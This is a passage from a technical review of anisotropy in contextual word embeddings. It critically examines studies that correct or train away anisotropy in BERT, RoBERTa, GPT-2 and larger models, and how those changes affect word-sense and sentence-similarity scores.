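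The same values also contained a lot of information about word senses. A probe trained on all of them in GPT-2 identified the senses of 20 ambiguous words with 88.3% accuracy. Accuracy rose slightly, to 89.8%, when Ait Hou and Hwa kept only the quarter of neurons that responded most differently to the senses. With only the neurons they call "sense-blind", it was still 83.6%. Such neurons had scored only 41.9% in a different test on SemCor, so whether neurons count as sense-blind seems to depend heavily on the words tested and how the neurons are selected.

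A shared word form matters little when a classifier chooses among the senses of one word. It matters more in a search across different words, where an occurrence of "bank" may match the wrong sense of "bank" before it matches a synonym. A difference in form, such as between "run" and "ran", can also push apart two occurrences of a word with the same sense. An experiment in the next section shows that verb tense can have a similar effect.

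## Removing anisotropy from finished embeddings and testing again

The most direct way to find out whether anisotropy hides word senses is to remove it from a model's finished vectors and repeat the test. In BERT and RoBERTa, such corrections have raised accuracy on the Word-in-Context test (WiC) by only about one percentage point. Some improve sentence-similarity scores by much more.

### Setting outlier coordinates to zero

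Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2020), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, looked for coordinates that are extreme in nearly every vector. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of 3.7 million token vectors. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every vector, and coordinate 77 had the lowest in 88%. When they set these coordinates to zero, both models became nearly isotropic, as measured by the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors.

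Luo and colleagues attribute the outliers to the position vectors that these models add to their input, some of which have extreme values at the same coordinates. They also trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position vectors, and outliers appeared only in the version with them. But the version without them had no information about word order and predicted text poorly, with a perplexity of 354 compared with 4.3 for the other version (lower is better). It may lack outliers because it learned so little.

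They then trained a linear probe to predict a token's position and found that the outliers contributed most to its output. They defined a coordinate's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its value. However, the probe had no bias term, and a large, nearly constant coordinate can act as one. Such a coordinate would show a high contribution even if it held no information about position.

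For the WiC test, Luo and colleagues judged a word to have the same sense in two sentences whenever the cosine between its two vectors exceeded a threshold. They tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and reported the best result for each model on the 5,428 pairs of WiC's training set.

| Model | Before zeroing | After zeroing |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67.5% (layer 7, threshold 0.7) | 68.4% (layer 10, threshold 0.5) |
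| RoBERTa | 69.0% (layer 10, threshold 0.9) | 69.9% (layer 11, threshold 0.6) |

Each gain is about 49 pairs. By the usual standard of two standard errors, a gain that size is distinguishable from chance only if fewer than about 600 pairs switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Luo and colleagues also chose the layer and threshold using the same pairs they scored, so all four accuracies are probably a little high.

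The choice of thresholds may have favoured the corrected vectors. Random pairs of RoBERTa vectors had an average cosine above 0.5 in nearly every layer, so the lower thresholds were of little use before the correction. The best threshold for the uncorrected vectors was 0.9, the highest tested. A threshold of 0.93 or 0.95 might have raised the original score and reduced the gain from the correction.

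Luo and colleagues trained linear classifiers on frozen sentence embeddings for three sentiment tests, and zeroing the outliers changed the best accuracy by at most half a point in either direction. Unlike cosine similarity, a classifier can learn to ignore a coordinate it doesn't need.

### Removing components cluster by cluster

Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space*, removed the strongest directions of variation as well as the offset. Mu and Viswanath's method, all-but-the-top, removes the same principal components from every vector. Rajaee and Pilehvar argued that contextual embeddings form clusters with different dominant directions, so they changed the procedure:

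1. Sort the token vectors into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of *k* centres.
2. Subtract each cluster's mean from its vectors.
3. Compute the principal components of each cluster separately and remove the top ones.

For BERT, they used 27 clusters and removed 12 components from each. They tuned both numbers on a sentence-similarity task, so the settings may not be the best for word senses.

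The second step can erase the distance between two senses of a word if they fall in different clusters, because it subtracts a different mean from each. With only 27 clusters for all tokens, closely related senses will often share a cluster, but more distinct uses may not.

BERT scored 60.0% on WiC with the original vectors, 60.7% after the global method and 61.0% after the cluster-wise method. Each score is the average of five runs with a small neural network trained on BERT's vectors. If the scores come from WiC's validation set, which has only 638 pairs, one percentage point is about six pairs.

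All three scores are well below the 67.5% that Luo and colleagues obtained from BERT with a cosine threshold. The two experiments used different data, but the gap suggests that the trained network did not use much of the sense information in the vectors. The experiment with the network is therefore a weak test of how the correction affected the separation of word senses.

### Verb tense and verb meaning

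Rajaee and Pilehvar also tested whether grammar can outweigh meaning in the vectors. They measured the Euclidean distances between occurrences of the same verb, using verbs from SemCor with at least two senses that each occurred ten times or more. Each cell gives the average distance before and after the cluster-wise correction.

| Model | Same tense, same meaning | Same tense, different meaning | Different tense, same meaning |
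|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 48.82 → 9.32 | 48.19 → 9.53 | 50.86 → 9.49 |
| BERT | 13.44 → 10.31 | 14.24 → 10.50 | 14.87 → 10.32 |
| RoBERTa | 5.89 → 4.78 | 6.31 → 5.00 | 6.86 → 4.89 |

In all three models, the original vectors for two occurrences with different meanings but the same tense were closer together than those for two occurrences with the same meaning but different tenses. A shared offset can't cause this, because it cancels out of Euclidean distances. Variation unrelated to meaning, in this case tense, reversed the order of similarity.

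The correction restored the desired order in every model, but it also removed much of the difference due to meaning. In BERT, the average distance added by a change of meaning fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and the distance added by a change of tense fell from 1.43 to 0.01.

In RoBERTa, the increase in distance due to a difference in meaning fell from 7.1% to 4.6% of the distance between occurrences with the same tense and meaning. Only GPT-2 clearly benefited on this measure. Its occurrences with different meanings were originally slightly closer together than those with the same meaning, but ended up 2.3% further apart.

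These averages don't show how much individual distances vary, so word senses in BERT's embeddings may be no harder to separate than before. But the averages suggest a reason for the small WiC gain. The components that Rajaee and Pilehvar removed seem to have held information about word sense as well as tense.

### The disagreement over GPT-2

Before correcting the vectors, Rajaee and Pilehvar checked whether subtracting each cluster's mean was enough to make them isotropic. With 20 clusters, the partition score, where 1 is isotropic, rose from 0.00005 to 0.26 for BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.60 for RoBERTa. GPT-2's score stayed below $10^{-40}$ for every number of clusters they tried, although Cai and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 is isotropic within its clusters.

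Rajaee and Pilehvar attribute the conflict to the use of different measures. Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity, but a plot of GPT-2's vectors after local centring shows them spread along a line. The objection is fair, because centring brings the average cosine close to 0 even when vectors are spread along a line.

The partition score isn't a reliable judge either, because a few extreme vectors can determine it. When Rajaee and Pilehvar subtracted only the overall mean, GPT-2's score was $2.5 \times 10^{-220}$. For $N$ vectors with zero mean, the partition function $Z(c)$ is at least $N$ in every direction, because $e^t \ge 1 + t$. A score $I$ therefore implies

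$$\max_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \exp(c \cdot x^{(n)}) \ge \frac{1}{I} \approx e^{505}$$

At least one vector must then extend more than 505 units from the mean, about ten times the typical distance between two occurrences of a verb in GPT-2. The massive activations at the first token of a text are a likely source. GPT-2's tiny score therefore shows that the cloud is extreme in some direction, but we can infer little from it about how ordinary words are distributed.

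### Moving words away from the start of a sentence

A word's position can also make vectors misleadingly similar. Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, found that BERT's vectors for words at the start of a sentence were unusually similar to each other. They changed the input rather than the vectors, adding a little text such as "She said:" before each sentence to move the target word to a later position without changing its meaning.

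| Text added | All WiC pairs | Both words first in their sentences | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 53.5% | 67.9% |
| Quotation marks around the sentence | 67.7% | 61.9% | 68.1% |
| "She said:" | 68.1% | 59.2% | 68.7% |
| "Document:" | 68.3% | 58.6% | 68.9% |

Without added text, a threshold on the last layer's cosines did little better than guessing when each target word came first in its sentence. Quotation marks raised accuracy on these pairs by 8.4 points. Judging from the percentages, such pairs make up only 6% or 7% of the test, so this gain had little effect on overall accuracy. Most of the gain from adding "Document:" came from other pairs, which suggests that the added text did more than correct for position.

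The poor result for first words also doesn't show that their vectors lack sense information. Wang and Zhang applied one threshold to all pairs, so if first words have higher cosines in general, too many of their pairs will exceed it. Testing those pairs with a separate threshold would show how much of the poor result this explains.

The same authors trained probes to decide whether two words had the same sense. One probe, a small neural network, was right 86% of the time with BERT's last-layer vectors but only about 60% of the time with those of GPT-2 and XLNet. Random words had average cosines of 0.97 in GPT-2 and 0.92 in XLNet. Wang and Zhang link the poor results to the uneven distribution of these vectors.

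This is the best evidence so far that extreme anisotropy could affect a trained classifier, but other explanations are possible. Coordinates with very large values can make a network hard to train even when the vectors contain the information it needs. Rajaee and Pilehvar's correction, for example, made classifiers learn faster on two other language tasks. Another possible explanation is that GPT-2 can't use the words after the target. Training the same probe on standardised vectors would help to distinguish these explanations.

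### Masking coordinates with the help of sense labels

In *Incremental Sense Weight Training for the Interpretation of Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019), Jiang, Yang and Choi tried to find the coordinates that matter least for each sense. Their algorithm repeatedly set random groups of coordinates to zero and gave a low weight to those whose removal raised the cosine similarity between occurrences of the same sense in SemCor. They then removed the 5% of coordinates with the lowest weights and repeated a nearest-neighbour test on standard word sense disambiguation data.

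Removing anisotropy gave mixed results. With BERT's last four layers joined into one vector, the score fell from 67.3 to 64.5. The last layer of BERT-large, used alone, gained 3 points, but in the 12-layer version only the first three layers improved. ELMo's combined layers lost 0.8 points, while single layers from three sizes of ELMo gained 0.3 to 0.9.

The experiment is a poor test of anisotropy, although it did change the vectors and measure sense discrimination before and after. A rogue dimension with a large, constant value raises the cosine between any two occurrences, including those with the same sense. The algorithm selects for high cosines within a sense, so it will tend to keep that dimension. It also doesn't check whether removing a coordinate makes different senses more alike.

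Bihani and Rayz's method, LASeR, removes anisotropy but also uses sense labels, so we can't tell how much of its larger separation between senses came from removing anisotropy.

### Whitening and the missing tests

Whitening removes the mean and gives every direction the same variance. In the version that *WhiteningBERT* (2021) applied to sentence embeddings, a vector $x$ becomes

$$\tilde{x} = (x - \mu)\, U D^{-1/2}$$

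where $U$ contains the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and $D$ its eigenvalues. The transformation enlarges directions of low variance as much as it shrinks directions of high variance, so it can amplify noise.

In *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024) tested whitening on sentence embeddings from eight models. LLaMA 2's IsoScore rose to nearly 1, but its average accuracy on seven classification tests fell from 81.4% to 66.4%. BERT's average fell from 79.5% to 76.3%, and the other six models also did worse.

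At first sight, this contradicts the mathematics, because a linear classifier can compensate for any invertible linear transformation. The likely explanation is that whitening isn't reliably invertible with so little data. If $N$ centred vectors span $N - 1$ dimensions, whitening gives

$$\tilde{x}_i \cdot \tilde{x}_j = \begin{cases} N - 1 & \text{if } i = j \\ -1 & \text{if } i \neq j \end{cases}$$

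All pairs then have the same cosine, whatever the original vectors were. LLaMA's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8% on a test with 3,777 product reviews, fewer than the model's 4,096 dimensions. On a test with 10,664 film reviews, it fell only from 87.1% to 75.9%. The larger drop on the smaller dataset fits this explanation if Forooghi and colleagues fitted the transformation to each dataset separately.

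If a word has 50 labelled occurrences and the whitening transformation is computed from only those 50 vectors, whitening removes all the structure among them. Researchers who use whitening to study word senses therefore have to compute the transformation from a much larger sample of other words.

No published test appears to compare recent large models' WiC or disambiguation scores before and after whitening. In the closest experiment, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2's 32 layers on WiC with cosines corrected for anisotropy and found the best results around layers 6 to 8, according to *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026). A peak in corrected scores doesn't show how much the correction contributed.

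Sajjad, Alam and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Post-processing on Contextualized Word Representations*, found that standardisation and all-but-the-top improved the performance of contextual embeddings on word similarity, analogies and text classification. They recommend standardisation as an essential step. These results don't show whether two senses of one word become easier to separate, and neither do Timkey and van Schijndel's gains on ratings of word pairs without context.

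### Larger gains on sentence similarity

The strongest results come from tests in which people rated the similarity of sentence pairs from 0 to 5. Researchers usually average the token vectors in each sentence, compute the cosine between the two averages and report its rank correlation with the ratings, multiplied by 100. The table below gives Rajaee and Pilehvar's scores, averaged over seven such test sets.

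| Model | Original vectors | Components removed globally | Components removed by cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 35.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 |
| BERT | 56.4 | 63.9 | 65.9 |
| RoBERTa | 52.8 | 65.4 | 67.2 |

An earlier method, BERT-flow, used a nonlinear correction. In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained a separate network to map BERT's sentence vectors to an isotropic normal distribution, without using any similarity ratings. BERT-large's scores rose by 8.2 points on average and by up to 12.7. The mapping is invertible, so it can't add information about a sentence, and the gain must come from making cosine similarity better reflect information already in the vectors.

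Li and colleagues point out that BERT's training compares context vectors with word vectors, but never compares two context vectors directly. So nothing in the training requires the cosine between two context vectors to reflect their similarity in meaning. They also found that BERT's vectors for rare words lie further from the origin than those for frequent words, so word frequency can distort comparisons.

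The mapping's effect depended on the data used to fit it. On one test set, the 12-layer BERT's score rose from 59.0 to 70.7 when Li and colleagues fitted the mapping to sentences from that set, but fell slightly to 58.6 when they used sentences from other sources. Averaging the last two layers instead of using the standard sentence vectors had already raised the score from 47.3 to 59.0, about as much as the best mapping added.

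Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening also improved sentence similarity for BERT and LLaMA, but not for models already fine-tuned to produce sentence embeddings. Whitening remains in use, and *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) applies it when choosing training examples for language models.

*Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency when computing the mean and covariance of static word vectors, instead of counting every word once. In two comparisons on sentence-level tasks, this raised the score from 52.2 to 66.9 and from 56.0 to 66.5. Contextual vectors sampled from running text already have this weighting, because frequent words appear more often in the sample.

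None of this proves that anisotropy caused the poor scores. Fuster-Baggetto and Fresno (2022) argued that it was not the root cause, and pointed to biases related to word frequency, word pieces, punctuation and capital letters. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius (2025), in *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models*, describe earlier work that improved BERT's scores by leaving such tokens out of the average.

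Stankevičius and Lukoševičius also applied corrections to random token vectors, which contain no information about meaning. On sentence similarity, the corrected random vectors scored almost as high as vectors derived from BERT. Two sentences that share words get similar averages even if the word vectors are random, so much of the score can come from word overlap. A better sentence-similarity score is therefore weak evidence that a correction has made word senses easier to distinguish.

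### Why sentence similarity gains more than WiC

Uniformly high cosines can't explain the difference. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the cosines, so compressing them all towards 1 leaves it unchanged. WiC accuracy also stays the same if the threshold is adjusted to match. To improve either score, a correction has to change the order of the pairs' cosines.

Part of the difference comes from the scales. Suppose that cosine similarity and true similarity follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, and that the more similar half of the pairs have the label "same". A threshold at the median is then right with probability

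$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

Near $r = 0.5$, raising the correlation by 0.01 raises accuracy by only about 0.37 percentage points. The table uses this formula to convert the WiC gains into gains in correlation.

| Correction | Model | Gain in WiC accuracy | Equivalent gain in correlation | Average gain on sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outliers set to zero | BERT | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
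| Outliers set to zero | RoBERTa | 0.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Components removed globally | BERT | 0.7 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| Components removed by cluster | BERT | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.5 |

This rough conversion suggests that zeroing the outliers helped WiC about as much as it helped sentence similarity, but that removing components helped sentence similarity more than three times as much as it helped WiC. One likely reason is that Rajaee and Pilehvar used a trained network for WiC, which could learn to discount irrelevant directions without the correction.

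Averaging token embeddings over a sentence also makes a shared offset more harmful. The offset is the same in every token, so averaging preserves it, while the parts that differ between tokens partly cancel. If $n$ tokens have differing parts of length 1 that are at right angles to each other, the average of those parts has length $1/\sqrt{n}$.

This affects long and short sentences differently. For example, an offset of length 10 gives two unrelated 16-token sentences a cosine of 0.9994. It gives two related 4-token sentences, whose averaged components have a cosine of 0.5, a cosine of 0.9988, so the unrelated pair looks more similar. Subtracting the offset changes the cosines to 0 for the unrelated pair and 0.5 for the related pair. WiC avoids this effect because it compares single words.

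Sentence averages also include punctuation and function words. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the vectors for full stops, commas, "the" and "of" reflect sentence structure, so "A man is crying." and "A woman is dancing." have similar averages despite their different content. Removing the dominant components reduced this effect. WiC uses only the vectors of its target words, so removing the components can help less there.

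Judging degrees of similarity may also depend on more dimensions than choosing between a few categories. Tsukagoshi and Sasano estimated that gte-Qwen2's vectors occupied about 38 dimensions with a prompt for sentence similarity, 22 with one for classification and 11 with one for clustering. When they removed dimensions from the vectors, performance also fell faster on sentence similarity than on the other two tasks. Spreading variance more evenly across dimensions could therefore help a graded comparison more than a choice between "same" and "different".

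Zhou and colleagues found that some WiC errors arise because a model divides a word's senses differently from the dictionary. Removing anisotropy can't correct those errors.

### Text clustering

Clustering texts by topic resembles sense induction, because both group vectors without labels. Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, clustered five collections of documents using embeddings from BERT and RoBERTa. They compared the raw vectors with versions reduced to ten dimensions by ordinary principal components, whitened principal components, and UMAP, a nonlinear method designed to keep near neighbours together.

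Whitening produced the most isotropic vectors and better clusters than the raw vectors. UMAP produced even better clusters, although it usually reduced isotropy. Ordinary principal components also reduced isotropy but left the clusters about as good as before. The pattern was similar with a version of k-means that uses only the vectors' directions, the version anisotropy should affect most.

Across 80 combinations of model, layers, dataset and method, the correlations between isotropy and clustering quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07. These figures pool datasets that differ in difficulty, which could hide a relationship within each one. The UMAP result avoids this problem because it compares methods on the same documents. It shows that vectors can become both more anisotropic and easier to cluster.

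## Training experiments on the causes and effects of anisotropy

Correcting vectors after training can't show how they became anisotropic, or whether the model would have learned better if they hadn't. Studies of training suggest that rare words, the optimiser and attention can all contribute to anisotropy, and that reducing it brings no consistent benefit. Very few of these studies test word senses, and those few also change much besides anisotropy.

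### How rare words come to share a direction

The best-known explanation concerns the output table, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. To predict the next token, a language model computes a final contextual embedding $h$, also called a hidden state, and gives token $l$ the probability

$$p_l = \frac{\exp(h \cdot w_l)}{\sum_k \exp(h \cdot w_k)}$$

where $w_l$ is the token's output vector. Many models tie their weights, which means that the output table also serves as the input table. Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, trained a translation model with tied weights and found that almost any two of its word vectors had a positive cosine. They called this representation degeneration.

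Their explanation follows from the way training changes the table. If the correct next token is $y$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes each vector by

$$\Delta w_l = \eta\,(\mathbb{1}[l = y] - p_l)\,h$$

where $\mathbb{1}[l = y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The correct token's vector moves towards $h$, and every other vector moves away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct answer, so nearly all its steps point away from the hidden states of other words' contexts. Over 90% of the words in the training data each made up less than 0.1% of the text. Most of the vocabulary therefore receives similar pushes and ends up pointing in similar directions.

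Gao and colleagues first analysed a word that never occurs in the training data. They proved that if some direction $v$ has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss keeps falling however far the word's vector moves along $v$. Such a direction exists exactly when the origin lies outside the convex hull of the hidden states, the smallest convex region that contains them all.

They also argue that layer normalisation makes this condition almost certain to hold, and a short calculation shows why. After layer normalisation, a hidden state has coordinates $g_i z_i + b_i$, where the $z_i$ add up to zero and the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are learned constants. Its dot product with the vector whose coordinates are $1/g_i$ is

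$$\sum_i \frac{g_i z_i + b_i}{g_i} = \sum_i z_i + \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{g_i}$$

This number is the same for every hidden state, so unless it is zero, either this vector or its opposite has a negative dot product with all of them.

For a word that does occur, but only in a small share $\varepsilon$ of sentences, the total loss is $(1-\varepsilon)f + \varepsilon g$, where $f$ is the average loss on sentences without the word and $g$ the average loss on sentences with it. Let $x^*$ be the best vector for $f$ alone and $x^*_\varepsilon$ the best vector for the total. If $f$ curves upwards by at least $\alpha$ in every direction, $g$ curves downwards by at most $\beta$ and never exceeds $B$ in size, then for small enough $\varepsilon$

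$$\lVert x^* - x^*_\varepsilon \rVert^2 \le \frac{4 \varepsilon B}{\alpha - \varepsilon(\alpha + \beta)}$$

The sentences that lack one rare word are almost the same as those that lack another, so the two words have almost the same $f$. Their best vectors must then lie close together.

Biś, Podkorytov and Liu gave a related account in *Too Much in Common* (2021). They point out that at each training step, every vector except the correct token's receives a gradient in the same direction, so over many steps the vectors acquire common components. The paper describes this as a drift rather than a narrow cone. A drift leaves the vectors' relative positions unchanged, so subtracting the mean undoes it.

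Both accounts concern the output embedding table, and the input table if the model ties its weights. They don't explain why hidden states are anisotropic. They assume that hidden states already point disproportionately in some direction, because otherwise the pushes on a rare word's embedding would largely cancel.

### Why a shared offset in the output table does little harm

Gao and colleagues conclude that the cone "largely limits the representation power of word embeddings". This can't be true of the part of the cone that comes from a shared offset. Adding the same vector $c$ to every output vector raises every score $h \cdot w_l$ by $h \cdot c$, and the probabilities stay the same. The gradient that the hidden state receives is

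$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = \sum_l p_l w_l - w_y$$

and $c$ cancels here too. In a model with separate input and output tables, an offset in the output table therefore has no effect on the predictions and doesn't directly push the hidden states anywhere.

Gao and colleagues nevertheless improved their models by adding a penalty on the average cosine between word vectors:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L + \frac{\gamma}{N^2} \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} \cos(w_i, w_j)$$

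On a standard language-modelling test, perplexity fell by 2.0 points (lower is better). Translation scores between English and German rose by about one point in each direction on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations. The offset doesn't affect the output probabilities, so the gains probably came from another effect of the penalty, such as its effect on the vectors when they are used as inputs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, later proved that the penalty can't always prevent degeneration.

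### The part played by the optimiser

The formula for $\Delta w_l$ also implies that plain gradient descent can't move the mean of an untied output table, because the probabilities add up to 1 and so the changes to all the vectors add up to zero. For example, if 90 rare words each move by −1 along some direction and 10 frequent words each move by +9, most of the vectors then point the same way, but their mean hasn't moved.

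Language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that breaks this balance. Adam keeps two running averages for each coordinate of each vector: the gradient, $m$, and the squared gradient, $v$, called the second moment. Each step is

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Rare words have small gradients and therefore a small $v$, so the division enlarges their steps. In the extreme case, all steps become equally long. The 90 rare words then move by −1 and the 10 frequent ones by only +1, which shifts the mean by −0.8.

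In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) identify the second moment in the Adam optimiser as a cause of anisotropy. Coupled Adam replaces each token's second moment with the average over the whole vocabulary. This gives all tokens the same step scale, so their steps add up to zero again. They report better embeddings and, when the training set was large enough, better model performance. Like the rare-word accounts, theirs concerns the embedding table, which has only one vector per token and so can't distinguish senses.

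Kulkarni and colleagues trained small language models with different settings and found that stronger weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, lowered the average cosine in the output table. This is what we would expect if the loss does nothing to correct an offset and weight decay gradually removes it.

Their results also show that a narrow cone can form without weight tying. The loss in the table below measures how badly the model predicts text.

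| Model size | Tables | Average cosine of output vectors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million parameters | Tied | 0.87 | 6.78 |
| 4 million parameters | Separate | 0.91 | 6.68 |
| 28 million parameters | Tied | 0.69 | 5.00 |
| 28 million parameters | Separate | 0.79 | 4.97 |
| 75 million parameters | Tied | 0.56 | 4.59 |
| 75 million parameters | Separate | 0.66 | 4.62 |

Tying reduced the average cosine at every size. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that this is because a vector that also serves as an input has to be easier to tell apart from the others. Their models used a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the average coordinate, so the calculation for layer normalisation doesn't apply to them. The output vectors were still very similar.

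The average cosine also fell as the models grew. Shravan's measurements of much larger models fit this trend, since five of the six input tables had an average cosine of 0.13 or less.

### Does self-attention make hidden states anisotropic?

Contextual embeddings are a transformer's hidden states, so explanations of anisotropy that concern the transformer's layers are more relevant to word senses. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that the layers themselves tend to produce anisotropy. They found it in language models that read characters instead of tokens, and in transformers for speech and images. Not all of these models predict tokens from a vocabulary with many rare words, so rare-word drift can't be the general cause.

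Attention does give a model a use for an offset. If all queries in a layer share an offset $a$, so that $q = a + q'$, the dot product of a query with a key $k$ becomes

$$q \cdot k = a \cdot k + q' \cdot k$$

The term $a \cdot k$ favours the same tokens whatever the query, which is how an attention sink behaves. Queries are linear functions of the layer's normalised hidden states, so a component shared by those states is one way to produce $a$. This makes anisotropy useful for attention, but not necessarily unavoidable.

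Machina and Mercer conclude that anisotropy isn't inherent to transformers. They found that the larger models in Pythia, a family of GPT-style models released in many sizes, have nearly isotropic embedding spaces, even though they use self-attention and were trained on ordinary next-token prediction. They tracked the models through training and found that the final layer normalisation learned to make the embeddings isotropic.

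The two positions conflict only if "inherent" means inevitable. Godey and colleagues show that anisotropy is common well beyond models with word-like vocabularies, while Machina and Mercer show that a standard transformer can end up without it. The two papers may also describe different parts of a model. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that, on average across the layers of Pythia-2.8B, one direction came to dominate the variance during training, but the final output could still be isotropic.

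Results from Kulkarni and colleagues' models support Machina and Mercer on this point. The models' output vectors had average pairwise cosines of up to 0.91, but the final hidden states of the last tokens in different texts had low cosines. Similarity among the output vectors was little guide to similarity among the hidden states, so a narrow cone in the output table is poor evidence that the contextual embeddings also lie in one.

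### Word frequency and the direction of gradients

Bernas and colleagues offer an explanation that covers both input embeddings and hidden states. For the input embeddings, they measured how far each token's vector strayed from its average position across training checkpoints, excluding the earliest ones. In six Pythia and SmolLM2 models, this distance correlated at about −0.5 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so frequent tokens tended to move less.

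The correlation was much weaker in two versions of EuroBERT, a multilingual encoder, at about −0.2 and +0.1. Bernas and colleagues treat EuroBERT as a weaker case of the same effect, but one of the two correlations has the opposite sign, which counts against that interpretation. They also note that rare tokens tend to have longer vectors. Dividing each distance by the vector's length would show how much of the correlation is explained by vector length.

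Their theory assumes that representations in a small region lie near a curved surface. A small displacement of length $t$ along the surface has one part in the tangent space, the flat plane that touches the surface, and another perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part comes only from curvature, so its length is roughly proportional to $t^2$. The gradient of a linear layer's weights is proportional to the layer's input, so updates in perpendicular directions are smaller than those in tangent directions by a factor of about $t$. Frequent tokens stay close to their centres, where $t$ is small, so training mainly strengthens the tangent directions. Later layers then depend more on those directions, and further updates strengthen them again.

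To test this, Bernas and colleagues approximated the tangent directions with the top principal components of hidden states from the first 30% of training. In ten models, they compared the gradient's squared strength along these directions with that along an equal number of perpendicular directions. In the middle layer of OLMo-1B, the squared strength per dimension was 59 times as high along the tangent directions as along the perpendicular ones early in training, and 22 times as high near the end. Removing the tangent directions usually made the gradients more isotropic, while removing the perpendicular ones changed little.

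The comparison is less informative than these ratios suggest. For a linear layer with centred inputs $x_j$ and output errors $\delta_j$, the gradient is

$$G = \sum_j \delta_j x_j^\top$$

If the errors are unrelated to the inputs, the squared strength of $G$ along a direction $q$ is on average proportional to $\sum_j (x_j \cdot q)^2$, which is the number of inputs times their variance along $q$. Directions with high variance would therefore receive strong gradients in almost any network. The results are consistent with dominant directions reinforcing themselves, but they don't show that word frequency made those directions dominant. The experiment subtracts the mean, so it addresses unequal variance and not the mean offset.

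### Adding isotropy during fine-tuning

If anisotropy limited what a model can do, training it to be more isotropic should help. Ding and colleagues tested this while fine-tuning BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on nine language-understanding tasks. They used three methods:

- The cosine penalty from Gao and colleagues, applied to the output vectors.
- Spectrum control, which penalises the singular values of the output matrix for deviating from a chosen curve that declines slowly.
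- A flow model like the one in BERT-flow, which maps hidden states to an isotropic normal distribution. They applied it only to BERT because of its cost.

Across about 100 comparisons with an uncorrected model, only two improvements were statistically significant, which is roughly what chance would produce. One was on a small test called WNLI. Several models with spectrum control scored exactly 56.34% on WNLI in every run, which suggests they gave the same answer to every question.

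Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned a multilingual version of BART for translation. BART is a transformer that takes one text as input and generates another. The table gives the partition score, where 1 is isotropic, and the BLEU score for each language pair.

| Method | English to Romanian: partition score | English to Romanian: BLEU | German to English: partition score | German to English: BLEU |
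|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.88 | 26.2 | 0.89 | 22.8 |
| Cosine penalty | 0.88 | 26.1 | 0.89 | 23.0 |
| Spectrum control | 1.00 | 22.9 | 1.00 | 16.3 |

The results for summarisation were similar but weaker. Spectrum control increased isotropy and lowered the main score by less than one point, while the cosine penalty changed neither. The flow model did about as well as the model with no correction but took several times as long to train.

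Ding and colleagues advise against isotropy calibration as a way to improve performance. Their results justify that advice for these methods but are weaker evidence about isotropy itself, because neither method made a model moderately more isotropic while leaving everything else intact. The cosine penalty hardly changed the partition score, so its failure to help shows little about isotropy. Spectrum control did change the score, but it also forced the weights of a trained model towards an arbitrary pattern and sometimes stopped the model from learning at all.

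*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes the dull, repetitive text that language models sometimes produce to anisotropic token representations. Its method trains the model to give tokens more distinct representations, then chooses each word with a companion procedure called contrastive search. The resulting text scored better in both human and automatic evaluations. The improvement comes from the training and the search procedure together, so we can't credit it to isotropy alone.

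### Training for more or less isotropy

Rudman and Eickhoff wanted a penalty that could push isotropy in either direction. Because IsoScore comes out too low on small batches, they used IsoScore*, which blends the covariance matrix of the current batch, $\Sigma_X$, with a stable one, $\Sigma_S$, computed from 250,000 token embeddings:

$$\Sigma_\zeta = (1 - \zeta)\,\Sigma_X + \zeta\,\Sigma_S$$

The weight $\zeta$ lies between 0 and 1, and the remaining steps are the same as for IsoScore. Their training method, I-STAR, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the task:

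$$L_{\text{I-STAR}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1 - \mathrm{IsoScore}^*)$$

The hidden states become more isotropic when $\lambda$ is positive and less isotropic when it is negative. Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine tasks with several values of $\lambda$. Performance tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on question answering, sentence similarity and a small test of logical inference.

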